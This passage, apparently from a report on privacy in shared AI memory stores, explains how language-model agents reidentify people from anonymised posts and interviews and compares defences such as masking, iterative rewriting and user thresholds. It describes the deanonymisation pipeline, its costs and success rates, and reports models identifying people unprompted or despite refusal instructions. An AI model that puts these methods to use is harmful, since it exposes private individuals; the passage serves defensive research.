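In the extract stage, a language model reads what someone has written and lists facts that might set that person apart, such as a trade, a region or an unusual hobby. In the search stage, software compares this list with each candidate's list and keeps the closest matches. A shared store does much the same when it looks for a lesson to fit a recipient's question. In the reason stage, a stronger model studies the shortlist and picks the best match, or decides that none is good enough. The calibrate stage ranks the guesses by confidence so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

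The last stage gives up some recall (the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies) for higher precision (the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct). An attacker who plans to blackmail hundreds of people will want to avoid wrong names, but one who wants to embarrass a single person may accept a doubtful guess.

Lermen and colleagues tested the method by matching 987 profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, with about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99 per cent precision, similarity search alone found 4.4 per cent of the targets, and adding the reason stage raised this to 45.1 per cent. Their adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent. A larger pool of candidates gave little protection. At 90 per cent precision, the share of targets found fell only from 68 to 55 per cent as the number of candidates grew from 1,000 to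 89,000.

#### The open web

In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues let an agent search the web instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates. They started with 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, summarised what each had posted, and had a model strip out names, links and account handles. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision was 90 per cent. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

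All 338 users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. Lermen and colleagues say that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, because someone who links to a CV may never have tried to stay anonymous. The anonymised summaries also kept employers, interests and the names of colleagues. The agent did worse on 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, identifying nine. Many of the 36 had talked about software engineering in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

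Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for the average internet user. They argue that their rate of wrong guesses should carry over, since a cautious attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often just because the targets are harder. That may be right, but precision can still fall. It also depends on how many targets the attacker could find at all, as their formula shows:

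precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match. For those targets, TPR (recall) is how often the attacker names the right person, and FMR is how often the attacker names the wrong one. FPIR is how often the attacker names someone for a target who has no match.

Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 50 per cent of findable people, misidentifies another 5 per cent of them, and wrongly names someone for 2 per cent of unfindable people. If everyone is findable, about 91 per cent of the attacker's identifications are correct. If only one person in 20 is findable, the same error rates bring that down to about 54 per cent. Contributors to a shared store are probably more like the second group, so a good share of the identifications would be wrong.

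An attacker can respond by requiring more confidence before accepting a match. In an experiment with Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that an attack could keep 90 per cent precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, and would still identify about 9 per cent of the targets that had one. Each Reddit profile drew on at least 100 comments, far more text than a lesson contains.

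### Interviews with known answers

Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the people it interviewed, so researchers can't count the matches they missed or confirm the ones they found. Wen and Li avoided this problem by building AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose identities they knew.

Wen and Li found their subjects on a Reddit forum where users introduce themselves and take questions from the public. A language model collected facts from web pages that each person had linked to, and another wrote an invented interview in which that person discussed using AI at work. Reviewers then removed names and other direct identifiers. To check that the invented interviews were realistic, Wen and Li mixed 50 of them with 50 of Anthropic's real interviews and asked 30 people to tell them apart. The participants were right 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

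Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting and web search (on or off). They blocked search results from the forum where they had found the people. The five strongest combinations identified the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of interviews. An answer could list several candidates and counted as correct if any of them was right, which is more lenient than scoring a single guess.

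Two of these five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. A company that serves a model can monitor it for misuse or train it to refuse, but can't do much about a copy on someone else's computer.

These two models and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, all open-weight, could identify 15 to 28 per cent of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training. This risk is probably lower for most contributors to a shared store, because the 822 people included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives, who are much more likely to appear in training data than a dentist in a small town.

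With search, the hard part was finding a page that named the person. The best configuration did so for only 53.3 per cent of interviews. Once the name appeared in the results, the models identified the person 91.2 per cent of the time on average. A distinctive public record mattered more than fame. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same credits.

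The models' confidence labels were also fairly reliable. For the six models with the most reliable labels, 18 to 45 per cent of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked high confidence. An attacker who didn't know the answers could use the labels to discard most of the wrong names.

AgentDoxx has a similar bias to the Hacker News test, because everyone in it had published information about themselves. Wen and Li warn against treating its results as a rate for the general population. Its result of 47 to 48 per cent is about 14 times the 3.4 per cent they verified in Anthropic's interviews, probably in large part because of how people were chosen. The two tests also used different models, and the real interviews had to pass the three-out-of-four rule.

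#### Masking names and telling models to refuse

Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had already solved, so average accuracy was 75.1 per cent before any defence was applied. The test measures how much a defence helps people known to be identifiable, so its figures aren't comparable with the 47 to 48 per cent for the full set.

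Entity masking, which automatically replaces names, places, dates and similar items with placeholders, reduced average accuracy to 62.0 per cent. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Masking changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters because the reviewers had already removed the obvious identifiers. The remaining text was ordinary wording, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time.

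A masking program could leave the dentist's anecdote unchanged for the same reason. Rewriting the text reduced accuracy more than masking did, but also lost some of the meaning.

Instructing the attacking model not to identify anyone reduced average accuracy the most, to 21.6 per cent, but the effect varied widely by model. Two configurations dropped to zero, GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting barely changed, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 42.7 to 47.6 per cent. When models withheld the name, they still gave a substantial description of the person in 58 per cent of cases, and in 37 per cent the name had already appeared in their search results.

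An operator could give the instruction to every recipient's assistant, which would stop some casual attempts to find out who a story is about. But this defence works only where the operator controls the model, so a recipient can avoid it by pasting the story into another model.

AI models can also identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question that required using the two together. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. A privacy instruction cut its average identification rate from 77 to 7 per cent, and its score on the business task fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A recipient's assistant could do something similar if it had access to a lesson and the recipient's contacts together, but nobody has tested that.

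### From a transcript to a lesson of two or three sentences

No study appears to have cut the same conversations down to short lessons and repeated the attack, so there is no measured reidentification rate for lessons. Two experiments did vary the number of details, but both concerned films.

Ko and colleagues reran the Netflix attack with OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave it between two and eight of a subscriber's ratings, with some errors, and asked it to find that subscriber among 1,000. Lermen and colleagues matched 9,781 Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with their posts in more specialised ones, and grouped the results by how many films each user had mentioned in both.

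| Experiment | Fewest details | | | Most details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, share found | 2 ratings: 79% | 4 ratings: 95% | 6 ratings: 97% | 8 ratings: 99% |
| Lermen and colleagues, recall at 90% precision | 1 film: 3% | 2–4 films: 8% | 5–9 films: 23% | 10 or more films: 48% |

More details made people easier to find in both experiments, but two details helped far more in Ko and colleagues' experiment than in Lermen and colleagues'. Ko and colleagues gave the model numerical ratings with approximate dates, and the Netflix records listed the same films in the same format. Lermen and colleagues had to infer ratings from casual remarks and search a pool almost ten times as large. Their experiment also isolates the effect of extra details less well, because people who mentioned more films had probably written more in general, whereas Ko and colleagues changed only the number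 of ratings.

Shortening a conversation to a lesson should lower the rate, other things being equal. A faithful lesson contains only information that was already in the conversation, so an ideal attacker would do at least as well with the full transcript. A real model might sometimes do better with the lesson because it contains less irrelevant text, but this probably wouldn't change the overall result. If a particular method can trace 3.4 per cent of a group's transcripts, it should trace a smaller percentage of single lessons drawn from them.

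How much lower the risk is for a lesson depends on which details it keeps. In Wen and Li's synthetic interviews, the interviewee spoke an average of about 800 words over eight answers. The first answer was only about 130 words long but contained nearly half of the personal facts, because people began by explaining what they do. The agents that tried to identify people in Anthropic's real interviews also based many of their searches on the opening exchange. A lesson that starts by describing who had the problem could keep the most identifying part of a conversation while dropping nine tenths of its length.

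The precision of each detail matters too, as Sweeney's switch from postcode to county showed. "Tell staff before treatment starts" contains nothing that a web search could link to a person, so its reidentification rate should be close to zero. The full anecdote about the dentist is only a sentence or two longer, but a practice website might confirm several of its details, so it could be nearly as likely to lead to a name as the original conversation.

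Short lessons also protect a contributor less if an attacker can combine several from that person, much as the agent combined clues across the ChatGPT conversations.

The rate could be higher or lower for conversations about other subjects. Anthropic's interviewees were answering questions about their jobs, which leave public traces. People who ask an assistant about an illness or a divorce may reveal less that a stranger can look up, but colleagues and relatives might recognise more. None of these attacks involved anyone who knew the target. No one has measured how often observers like the dentist's receptionist could identify people from transcripts, and the rate could well be higher than 3.4 per cent.

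Even a low rate of tracing would expose many people in a large store. At Li's price of under 50 cents per attempt, one pass over all 1,250 interviews would cost at most $625, or less than $15 for each of the 43 people whom Wen and Li found. This figure is rough because verifying those matches took repeated runs. If lessons were ten times harder to trace than transcripts, 0.34 per cent of them would lead to a person. The cost would rise to about $150 per person found, and a store with one lesson from each of a million contributors would still expose 3,400 of them.

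## Rewriting a conversation as a lesson without identifying details

An operator can lower that number by rewriting each conversation before anything from it enters the shared store, but summarising alone isn't enough. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) is a benchmark of persona skills, which are files that let an agent act like a particular person. It counts distilling as a source of leaks because distilling gathers personal signals from many records into one compact, easily shared file. A lesson about staff meetings isn't meant to imitate anyone, but the model that writes it could concentrate a contributor's details in the same way.

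Li and colleagues compared the main rewriting methods on the 53 Anthropic interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. They rewrote the interviews with each method, then had three models with web search (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) try to identify the interviewees. To measure how much useful information remained, they listed 340 facts about who the interviewees were and 732 about how they used AI. They paired each fact about a person with each fact about that person's use of AI, and counted a pair as kept only if a judging model could recover both facts from the rewritten text.

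### Entity masking

Masking tools such as Microsoft's open-source Presidio are fast and cheap, but they change only names, dates and similar items. After Presidio processed the 53 interviews, 95.6 per cent of the pairs survived, but the attackers still identified 26 to 40 of the interviewees, depending on the model. Most of the people in Wen and Li's synthetic interviews also remained identifiable after masking.

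Ordinary wording can reveal a fact without naming it. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote online about walking past to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. A reader who remembers the shark costumes at the 2015 Super Bowl half-time show can work out that the writer lived in Glendale, although the comment names no place.

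In another of their examples, the writer was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now. Either number reveals the writer's age. A tool that hides only one of them scores about 50 per cent on a standard count of hidden items, but a reader can still work out the age. An operator who judges a masking tool by the share of items it catches could therefore wrongly conclude that the writer's age was partly protected.

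Masking also makes text harder to read. People rated the readability of short online comments at 0.38 out of 1 when Microsoft's Azure service had masked them, and at 0.89 when a language model had anonymised them. This matters less for a lesson, where the recipient's assistant can fill a slot such as {treatment} with the recipient's own details.

### A single rewrite by a language model

A language model can also remove or blur details that no masking tool would recognise, such as the parent's practice. The simplest way is to use a single prompt, and Li and colleagues tried two versions. The short one, an instruction to remove sensitive information while keeping the insight, left 11 to 18 of the 53 people identifiable and kept 87.0 per cent of the pairs. The detailed one listed what to generalise, including organisations, tools and distinctive projects, but also included an instruction to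 make small edits and leave everything else as intact as possible. It left 23 to 33 people identifiable and kept 96.5 per cent of the pairs.

The prompt that looks more careful protected people less, probably because it included an instruction to change as little as possible. Systems like ShareMem, which also rely on a list of instructions, could have the same problem. A prompt that names every kind of detail to remove may still fail if it also includes an instruction to preserve the case.

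Single rewrites also introduced errors. Li and colleagues had people check 16 passages from each prompt, and they found false information in half of those from the short prompt and 31 per cent of those from the detailed one. These samples are small, but a false detail in a lesson could mislead every recipient who retrieves it.

Rewording a conversation without targeting the identifying details does little to protect the user. Staab and colleagues tested a model built only to paraphrase, and it gave slight protection while badly damaging the text.

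### Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker

Staab and colleagues used one model's inferences about a text's author to guide another model's rewriting. In each round, the first model tries to infer eight attributes of the author: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. It also lists the clues it used. The second model removes or generalises those clues, and the first tries again on the new version. The process stops when the first model can't infer anything more or after a fixed number of rounds.

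They tested the rewriting method on 426 profiles of real Reddit users. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7 per cent of the known attributes from the original comments and 66.3 per cent after Azure's masking. Three rounds of rewriting reduced this to 45.3 per cent, and five rounds to 41.6 per cent. Much of the reduction depended on the attacker's explanations. Five rounds without them protected people less than two rounds with them. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

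The rewriting worked best on precise details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer the author's city in 1.3 per cent of cases but the country in 46.1 per cent. This is good for privacy, since millions of people can share a country. Some of the remaining inferences were guesses based on stereotypes. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the author is a woman even after the rewriting has removed all direct evidence.

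The method's main weakness is its fixed list of eight attributes, which doesn't include taking over a parent's practice or having cancer. The attacker also tries to profile only the author, so nothing directs the rewriting model to the details about the hygienist and her husband's death. On the 53 interviews, the method left 10 to 12 people identifiable and kept 66.3 per cent of the pairs.

Staab and colleagues also say that their method can't guarantee protection against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge. More capable attackers probably exist now. Wen and Li describe the improvement in identification between OpenAI models from April 2025 and July 2026 as a qualitative shift, and GPT-4 is older than both.

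#### Where the rewriting runs

Using a powerful model from another company means sending that company the original conversation. Running a small model locally avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that small models cut far too much. When the Staab method was run with Llama 3 8B, which fits on a home computer, a judging model gave the results 3.5 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. The small model acting as the attacker kept reporting clues that weren't there, so the rewriting model kept deleting text.

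Duan and colleagues added a step where the model checks each supposed clue before anyone acts on it. The meaning score doubled to 7.1. A much larger model could infer 21 per cent of the private attributes from the result, compared with 19 per cent without the check and 44 per cent from the original text. An operator that already runs its assistant on its own large model needs this less, but a small company building a store of lessons on rented models might need it.

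### Finding the risky details before replacing them

Li and colleagues designed AURA (Anonymization with Utility-Retention Adaptation) to separate two steps that the earlier methods combine. It first identifies which details in a given text pose a privacy risk, then decides what to replace them with.

The process starts with an attack in which an agent with web search tries to identify the person from the original text. A model turns the evidence the agent used into extra categories for the attacker's list, such as research area, tools or career stage. AURA then runs the Staab method with the longer list for up to five rounds. It uses the result only to find which passages changed, and blanks out those passages in the original.

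Next, a model fills the blanks in four different ways and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Other models check each version for information an attacker could still infer, details that are still too specific, and useful content that was lost. AURA picks the version that leaks least among those that aren't too specific, and considers usefulness only to break ties.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs of facts kept |
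|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity masking (Presidio) | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Single rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Single rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes (three versions) | 3–8 | 9–14 | 4–10 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, adaptive list (three versions) | 2–4 | 6–7 | 0–2 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
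| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

The adaptive versions left between 0 and 7 of the 53 people identifiable. A fourth version, which dropped the eight standard attributes, did about as well but kept only 69.4 per cent of the pairs. Most of the gain in privacy came from the longer list. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model and only the eight standard attributes, AURA and the Staab method were about equally protective, with 32 and 33 identifications across the three attackers. AURA kept 72.7 per cent of the pairs, and the Staab method kept 66.3 per cent. Replacing only the risky passages therefore seems to preserve useful content, although the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 0.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

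A store of lessons would probably lose less than these percentages suggest, because lessons mostly depend on facts about how people used AI. The adaptive versions kept at least 96 per cent of those facts, and 70 to 75 per cent of the facts about who the people were. The dentist's advice about timing can be kept without biographical details, except where it depends on them.

Readers still found false information in 13 per cent of the passages AURA rewrote. One passage changed a student close to finishing a doctorate into someone who had recently finished a research project, and another changed a supervisor into a colleague. Both changes are harmless in a lesson about checking an AI's work, but they would matter in a lesson about handling a supervisor.

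The initial attack could add as much as $500,000 to the cost of processing a million texts, based on the price of under 50 cents per attempt in Li's first experiment. The attack also sends search engines queries drawn from the contributor's conversation. An operator could reduce the cost by drafting the lessons first and attacking only those that still include a case.

Wen and Li tried a cheaper way to find risky passages. They trained a small open-weight model on records of earlier attacks to mark the wording that had led attackers to a name. Deleting the marked passages reduced the attacks' average accuracy on 143 test interviews from 75.1 to 35.1 per cent, while masking reduced it to 62.0 per cent. The deletions changed only 2.64 per cent of the characters.

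#### Differentially private rewriting

The last four rows of the table come from DP-MLM, a method that replaces words one at a time with an amount of randomness set by ε. A smaller ε means more randomness. At ε = 10, nobody was identifiable, but the output was a string of unrelated words from which the judge could recover nothing. At ε = 50 and above, the text kept 51 to 59 per cent of the pairs and up to 13 people were identifiable. Overall, AURA's adaptive versions did better on both measures than DP-MLM at those settings. These results cover only one method of word-by-word replacement and don't rule out other uses of differential privacy.

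#### What a sample of known successes can show

Li and colleagues chose the 53 interviews because an attack had already worked on them, so the test is demanding, and 7 out of 53 is not the share of ordinary users who would remain identifiable. If the other 1,197 interviews were all safe, the share would be 7 out of 1,250, or about 0.6 per cent, but nobody has checked whether they are.

Choosing only successful matches also makes every method look somewhat better than it is. Some of the original matches may have depended on a lucky search and would have failed on a second attempt even without rewriting. The published comparison has no row for unedited transcripts, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from 53 is due to luck. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since they were all tested on the same transcripts against the same attackers.

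The numbers are small. Zero identifications out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7 per cent, and seven out of 53 is compatible with a rate between 5.5 and 25.3 per cent. All three attackers were also strangers using the web.

### What the 74 per cent figure measures

One experiment, in *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), did give the attacker some personal knowledge. The paper's best-known result is that Azure's masking tool failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a set of medical texts, which does not mean that 74 per cent of the patients were identified.

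Xin and colleagues split each record into single claims, such as "she does not drink alcohol". They assumed the attacker already knew three claims from a person's record, picked at random and reworded. The attacker searched the masked records for the one that best fitted those three. A model then compared that record with the person's original, claim by claim, and scored how much of the original was missing, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average for Azure was 0.26, so the attacker could recover, on average, about 74 per cent of the person's original record.

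The figure means little without a comparison. Xin and colleagues ran the same test on real ChatGPT conversations, which are closer to the material that a shared store of lessons would draw on.

| What the attacker has | Medical texts: share recoverable | ChatGPT conversations: share recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| The three known claims only | 20% | 35% |
| Text after the Staab method | 47% | 54% |
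| Text after a single rewrite and paraphrase | 67% | 62% |
| Text after Azure's masking | 74% | 74% |
| Unedited text | 85% | 85% |

Azure's masking thus reduced the leak by only 11 points compared with unedited text. The tool scored 0.99 out of 1 on the medical texts when judged on the items it is meant to catch. But the attacker could still find the right record 79 per cent of the time, because symptoms, habits and test results don't count as identifiers.

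The medical texts are also less sensitive than they sound, because they describe invented patients from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The experiment measures attribute disclosure to someone who already knows the person and knows that their record is in the collection. A colleague of the dentist could be in that position, but would normally see one retrieved lesson rather than the whole store.

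Xin and colleagues also generated new medical texts with a differentially private model. Only about 10 per cent of the original information was recoverable, even with a very loose privacy setting. But a model that used these texts answered only 42 per cent of the exam questions correctly, compared with 44 per cent when it had no patient description.

### The dentist's story at four levels

The same case can become a lesson at several levels of detail.

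| Level | Lesson |
|---|---|
| 1. Names removed | A paediatric dentist in a small town, who had taken over a parent's practice, had to shorten the opening hours during chemotherapy. The dentist told the staff at a short meeting before the first treatment, and it went well. |
| 2. Details broadened | The owner of a small health practice had to shorten the opening hours during medical treatment. The owner told the staff at a short meeting before it began, and it went well. |
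| 3. Situation and result only | Someone who ran a small business told the staff about a period of shorter hours at a meeting beforehand, and it went well. |
| 4. General rule | Tell staff about shorter hours before they begin, and decide in advance how much of the reason to give. |

At the first level, the recipient loses nothing useful, since a stranger's name wouldn't help anyone plan a meeting. But this level gives the contributor very little protection, because every detail used in the earlier calculation is still there. The patient's father, who has noticed the shorter hours, still has a one in three chance of picking the right dentist.

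Broadening the details greatly reduces those odds. Suppose the country has 60,000 owners of small health practices and 5 per cent of them cut their hours this year. About 3,000 people then fit the story, so the father's suspicion has roughly a one in 3,000 chance of being correct. The receptionist might still be reminded of a meeting she attended, but she couldn't be confident it was the same one. The calculation fails if the assistant is sold only to dentists, because everyone would then know that "a small health practice" means a dental practice.

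At the second level, the recipient can no longer see that the lesson matches their own situation. Someone about to start chemotherapy would like to know that the advice worked for chemotherapy, which can last for months and may be hard to hide.

The third level doesn't mention the illness, so even a correct guess reveals only that someone held a meeting about opening hours. But the lesson is now so general that it could be about roadworks outside the building, because it leaves out the difficult part of the dentist's question, which was how to tell the staff about a serious illness.

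An observer can't tell from the general rule whether it came from a particular case. The recipient can't either, and so doesn't know whether anyone has tried the advice. A language model could probably have given the same advice without a shared store of lessons, in which case the lesson is safe but doesn't improve the model's advice.

#### How much a recipient needs the case

Research on coding agents suggests that leaving out the details of a specific case often doesn't make a lesson less useful. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) compared full records of past tasks with short, abstract insights drawn from them, and found that the insights transferred better to new kinds of task. Agents given a full record sometimes copied its exact commands into a setting where they didn't work. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also reports that raw records can worsen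 later performance where abstract insights do not.

Detail is more useful when the new task closely resembles the old one, so the system in *Learning How to Remember* (2026) uses detailed memories for very similar tasks and abstract ones for the rest. In a store shared between users, that rule would give the most detail to the recipients most likely to know the contributor. An operator may therefore have to give those recipients less detail than would be most useful.

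Storing the reason a detail mattered, instead of the detail itself, may keep more of the lesson's value. Instead of mentioning the parent's practice, a lesson could read, "If long-serving staff know you well, tell them about a health problem in person before your hours change." This wording keeps the condition under which the advice worked, and it fits many workplaces. Nobody seems to have tested whether models can do this reliably.

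### When the problem is the identifying detail

Broadening the details doesn't prevent identification if the problem is rare. Suppose the dentist had asked how to tell families that a faulty steriliser meant their children needed blood tests. Perhaps only one practice in the country had to do this last year, and the local newspaper named it. Removing the trade, the town and the parent wouldn't hide the practice, because anyone who searched for the problem would find the article.

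The scientists in Anthropic's interviews are in a similar position, since their research topics identify them by name. Li and colleagues give a made-up example of someone who models how vibrations from nearby equipment disturb a sensitive instrument. AURA's version still mentions noise from vibrations and measuring equipment. The Staab method reduces it to outside factors affecting data collection tools in "a technical field". The Staab version is safer, but a person with the same problem would hardly recognise it.

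An operator can start by checking what the lesson would add to the public story. If the newspaper has already reported the fault, the blood tests and the letter to families, then a lesson about the wording of the letter reveals little except that the dentist consulted an assistant. But the dentist may have told the assistant something that had not been made public, such as that a nurse had reported the fault a month earlier. The lesson "admit it in the first letter if staff had already raised the problem" contains no personal details, but it would reveal the nurse's report to anyone who found the article.

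If the private part can't be separated from the advice, the operator should keep the lesson out of the shared store. The lesson can still help the dentist, and it could be released later if enough other people bring the same problem. The operator could also write a lesson from public guidance on notifying patients, without using the conversation. Rewriting tools don't withhold text by default. AURA returns the best of its four versions even when none is general enough. That makes sense for a researcher who needs every interview, but a store with thousands of lessons can discard one with little loss.

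### Replacing details with false ones

Software can replace a detail with an invented one instead of removing it. The paediatric dentist in a small town could become a vet in a coastal city, and the chemotherapy could become back surgery. The story stays vivid, and an attacker who believes it will search in the wrong place.

Wen and Li tested this on the same 143 interviews by having a model replace personal details with plausible false values of the same kind. Average accuracy fell from 75.1 to 34.2 per cent. In 44 interviews, no attacker could identify the person. The strongest attacker still succeeded in 56.6 per cent of all the interviews, partly because the replacements missed some passages that repeated the same fact. Several models also treated contradictions between the false details and the rest of the interview as transcript errors, and still identified the right person.

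Deleting the passages that Wen and Li's trained model marked worked almost as well as inserting false details, at 35.1 per cent. If anything, the comparison favours false details, since that method had a list of the person's true attributes to work from. Replacing true details with false ones therefore adds little privacy over deleting them.

Text with false details reads better than text with placeholders. In *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), realistic false details preserved 94.85 per cent of a message's meaning on an automatic measure, compared with 81.59 per cent for placeholders. But that system protects a user's own messages on their way to an AI company, and restores the real details before the user sees the reply. The recipient of a lesson would never get the real details, and so would believe that an invented one, such as a vet's back surgery, was true.

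An invented detail matters more if the advice relies on it. Staff may respond quite differently to a boss with cancer than to a boss with a bad back, so if the lesson swaps one for the other, "it went well" is no longer evidence for the case described. The system in *IncogniText* (2024) inserts false attributes to mislead attackers, and the model that judged its output counted them as hallucinations. When Duan and colleagues tested the same method, only about 35 per cent of the rewritten conversations were free of unsupported information.

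An invented case can also fit a real person. There may well be a vet in a coastal city who has just had back surgery, and that vet's staff could conclude that their employer had discussed them with a chatbot. Wen and Li warn that sending an attacker to an unrelated person shifts the harm instead of removing it.

Labelling an example as invented would avoid misleading the recipient. However, the recipient's assistant could drop the label when retelling the story, and Hu and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored labels on other users' preferences. It would be safer to store only the general rule and let the recipient's assistant make up an illustration when one would help. The assistant could then identify the illustration as fictional, and it couldn't reveal the dentist's story because it would never have seen it.

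## Requiring several users behind each lesson

Rewriting deals with one conversation at a time. An operator can also hold a lesson back until similar conversations from at least k different users support it. With k set at 10, the dentist's advice would stay out of the shared store until nine other people had reported something similar.

The rule comes from k-anonymity, a standard for tables of personal data. Sweeney (2002), in *K-Anonymity*, defined a release as k-anonymous if each person's record is indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 other people in it. A hospital could achieve this by replacing ages with ranges and towns with regions until each row looks like at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows a patient's age and town would then find at least k matching rows and could only guess which is the patient's.

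A store of lessons has no rows to compare, so the operator counts the users whose conversations support each lesson. This protects users less than comparing rows would, because ten people can support a lesson whose text describes only one of them. If a model summarises ten conversations and uses a dentist's as its example, the dentist's receptionist will recognise it as easily as if the lesson came from that conversation alone.

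Some researchers use k for the number of people who fit a text, regardless of who contributed it. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) estimates this number for a single query, out of a population of 400 million. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a system of medical agents that learn lessons from earlier cases, applies the same measure to patient visits. A model acting as the attacker picked out the quasi-identifiers in 453 visits, and the median number of people who fit a visit was 7,916. A lesson can come from enough users but fit too few people, or the reverse, so an operator would ideally check both numbers.

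### From a group of conversations to a lesson

The software first groups conversations with similar meanings. It then counts the people in each group, not the conversations, since a dentist who raises the subject in eight chats is still one contributor. The operator therefore has to keep a record of which accounts support which lesson, and that record is personal data even if the lesson is not.

Next, a model writes the lesson from what the group has in common. The threshold should apply to each detail as well as to the topic. If 20 people asked about announcing shorter hours and the threshold, k, is 10, the lesson should include a detail only if at least 10 of them share it.

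| Detail | Contributors who share it |
|---|---|
| Shorter opening hours | 20 |
| The owner is ill | 12 |
| The business is a family firm | 11 |
| The owner is ill and the business is a family firm | 4 |
| The owner is having chemotherapy | 3 |
| The owner took over from a parent | 1 |

The lesson can mention an ill owner or a family firm, but not both, because only four people fit both descriptions. Finally, a person or another model reads the finished text without seeing the conversations and looks for anything that could still identify someone.

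### How Clio does it

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, applies most of these steps to real conversations. It summarises for analysts how people use Claude and doesn't supply lessons to other users' assistants, so its effect on other users is indirect. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that they commissioned new training data on topics Clio found, without using the conversations themselves.

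*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out personal information and all proper nouns. Each answer is called a facet. Software groups facets with similar meanings into clusters and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic doesn't publish the minimums.

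A larger model then reads 50 facets from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. The prompt calls for a title that reflects most of the facets. This instruction has the same purpose as counting the supporters of each detail, but the software does not count them.

In the last stage, a model audits each summary and rates it from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio drops summaries that contain private information. Anthropic accepts a rating of 3, which means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

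Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations to see how much private content each stage left. It rated about 10 per cent of the raw conversations 1 or 2. After the first summaries, that share fell to about 1.5 per cent. Almost all the cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The final zero is less conclusive than it looks, because 5,000 conversations produce far fewer clusters. If there were 100 clusters, a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent would be compatible with finding no private ones. The result also depends on the auditor, which was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test summaries. But Tamkin and colleagues made the private test summaries by inserting invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into clean ones. The auditor could pass this test and still miss a combination of ordinary details that identifies someone.

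Clio's summaries also need less detail than lessons do. An analyst only needs to know that people asked how to announce shorter hours, but the recipient of a lesson needs to know what worked and in what circumstances.

### When k contributors aren't enough

Suppose a lesson needs at least four users behind it (k = 4), and the dentist, receptionist, hygienist and bookkeeper at one practice each ask the assistant how to manage while the owner has chemotherapy. The lesson meets the threshold, but all four conversations are about the same person. Writing the lesson from what the conversations have in common makes the owner easier to identify, because they share the trade, the town and the diagnosis.

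*Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared by many users and agents, treats every user as independent but acknowledges that real users share secrets with others in their teams and organisations. An operator could require contributors from k different employers for each lesson, but would have to know where they work.

Unrelated people can have something distinctive in common too. Before Anthropic released clusters from three outside research projects in 2026, it gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify anyone in them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description contained phrases unique to that tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm, since it exposed no person or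 organisation, but still plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster "substantially".

#### Everyone shares the secret

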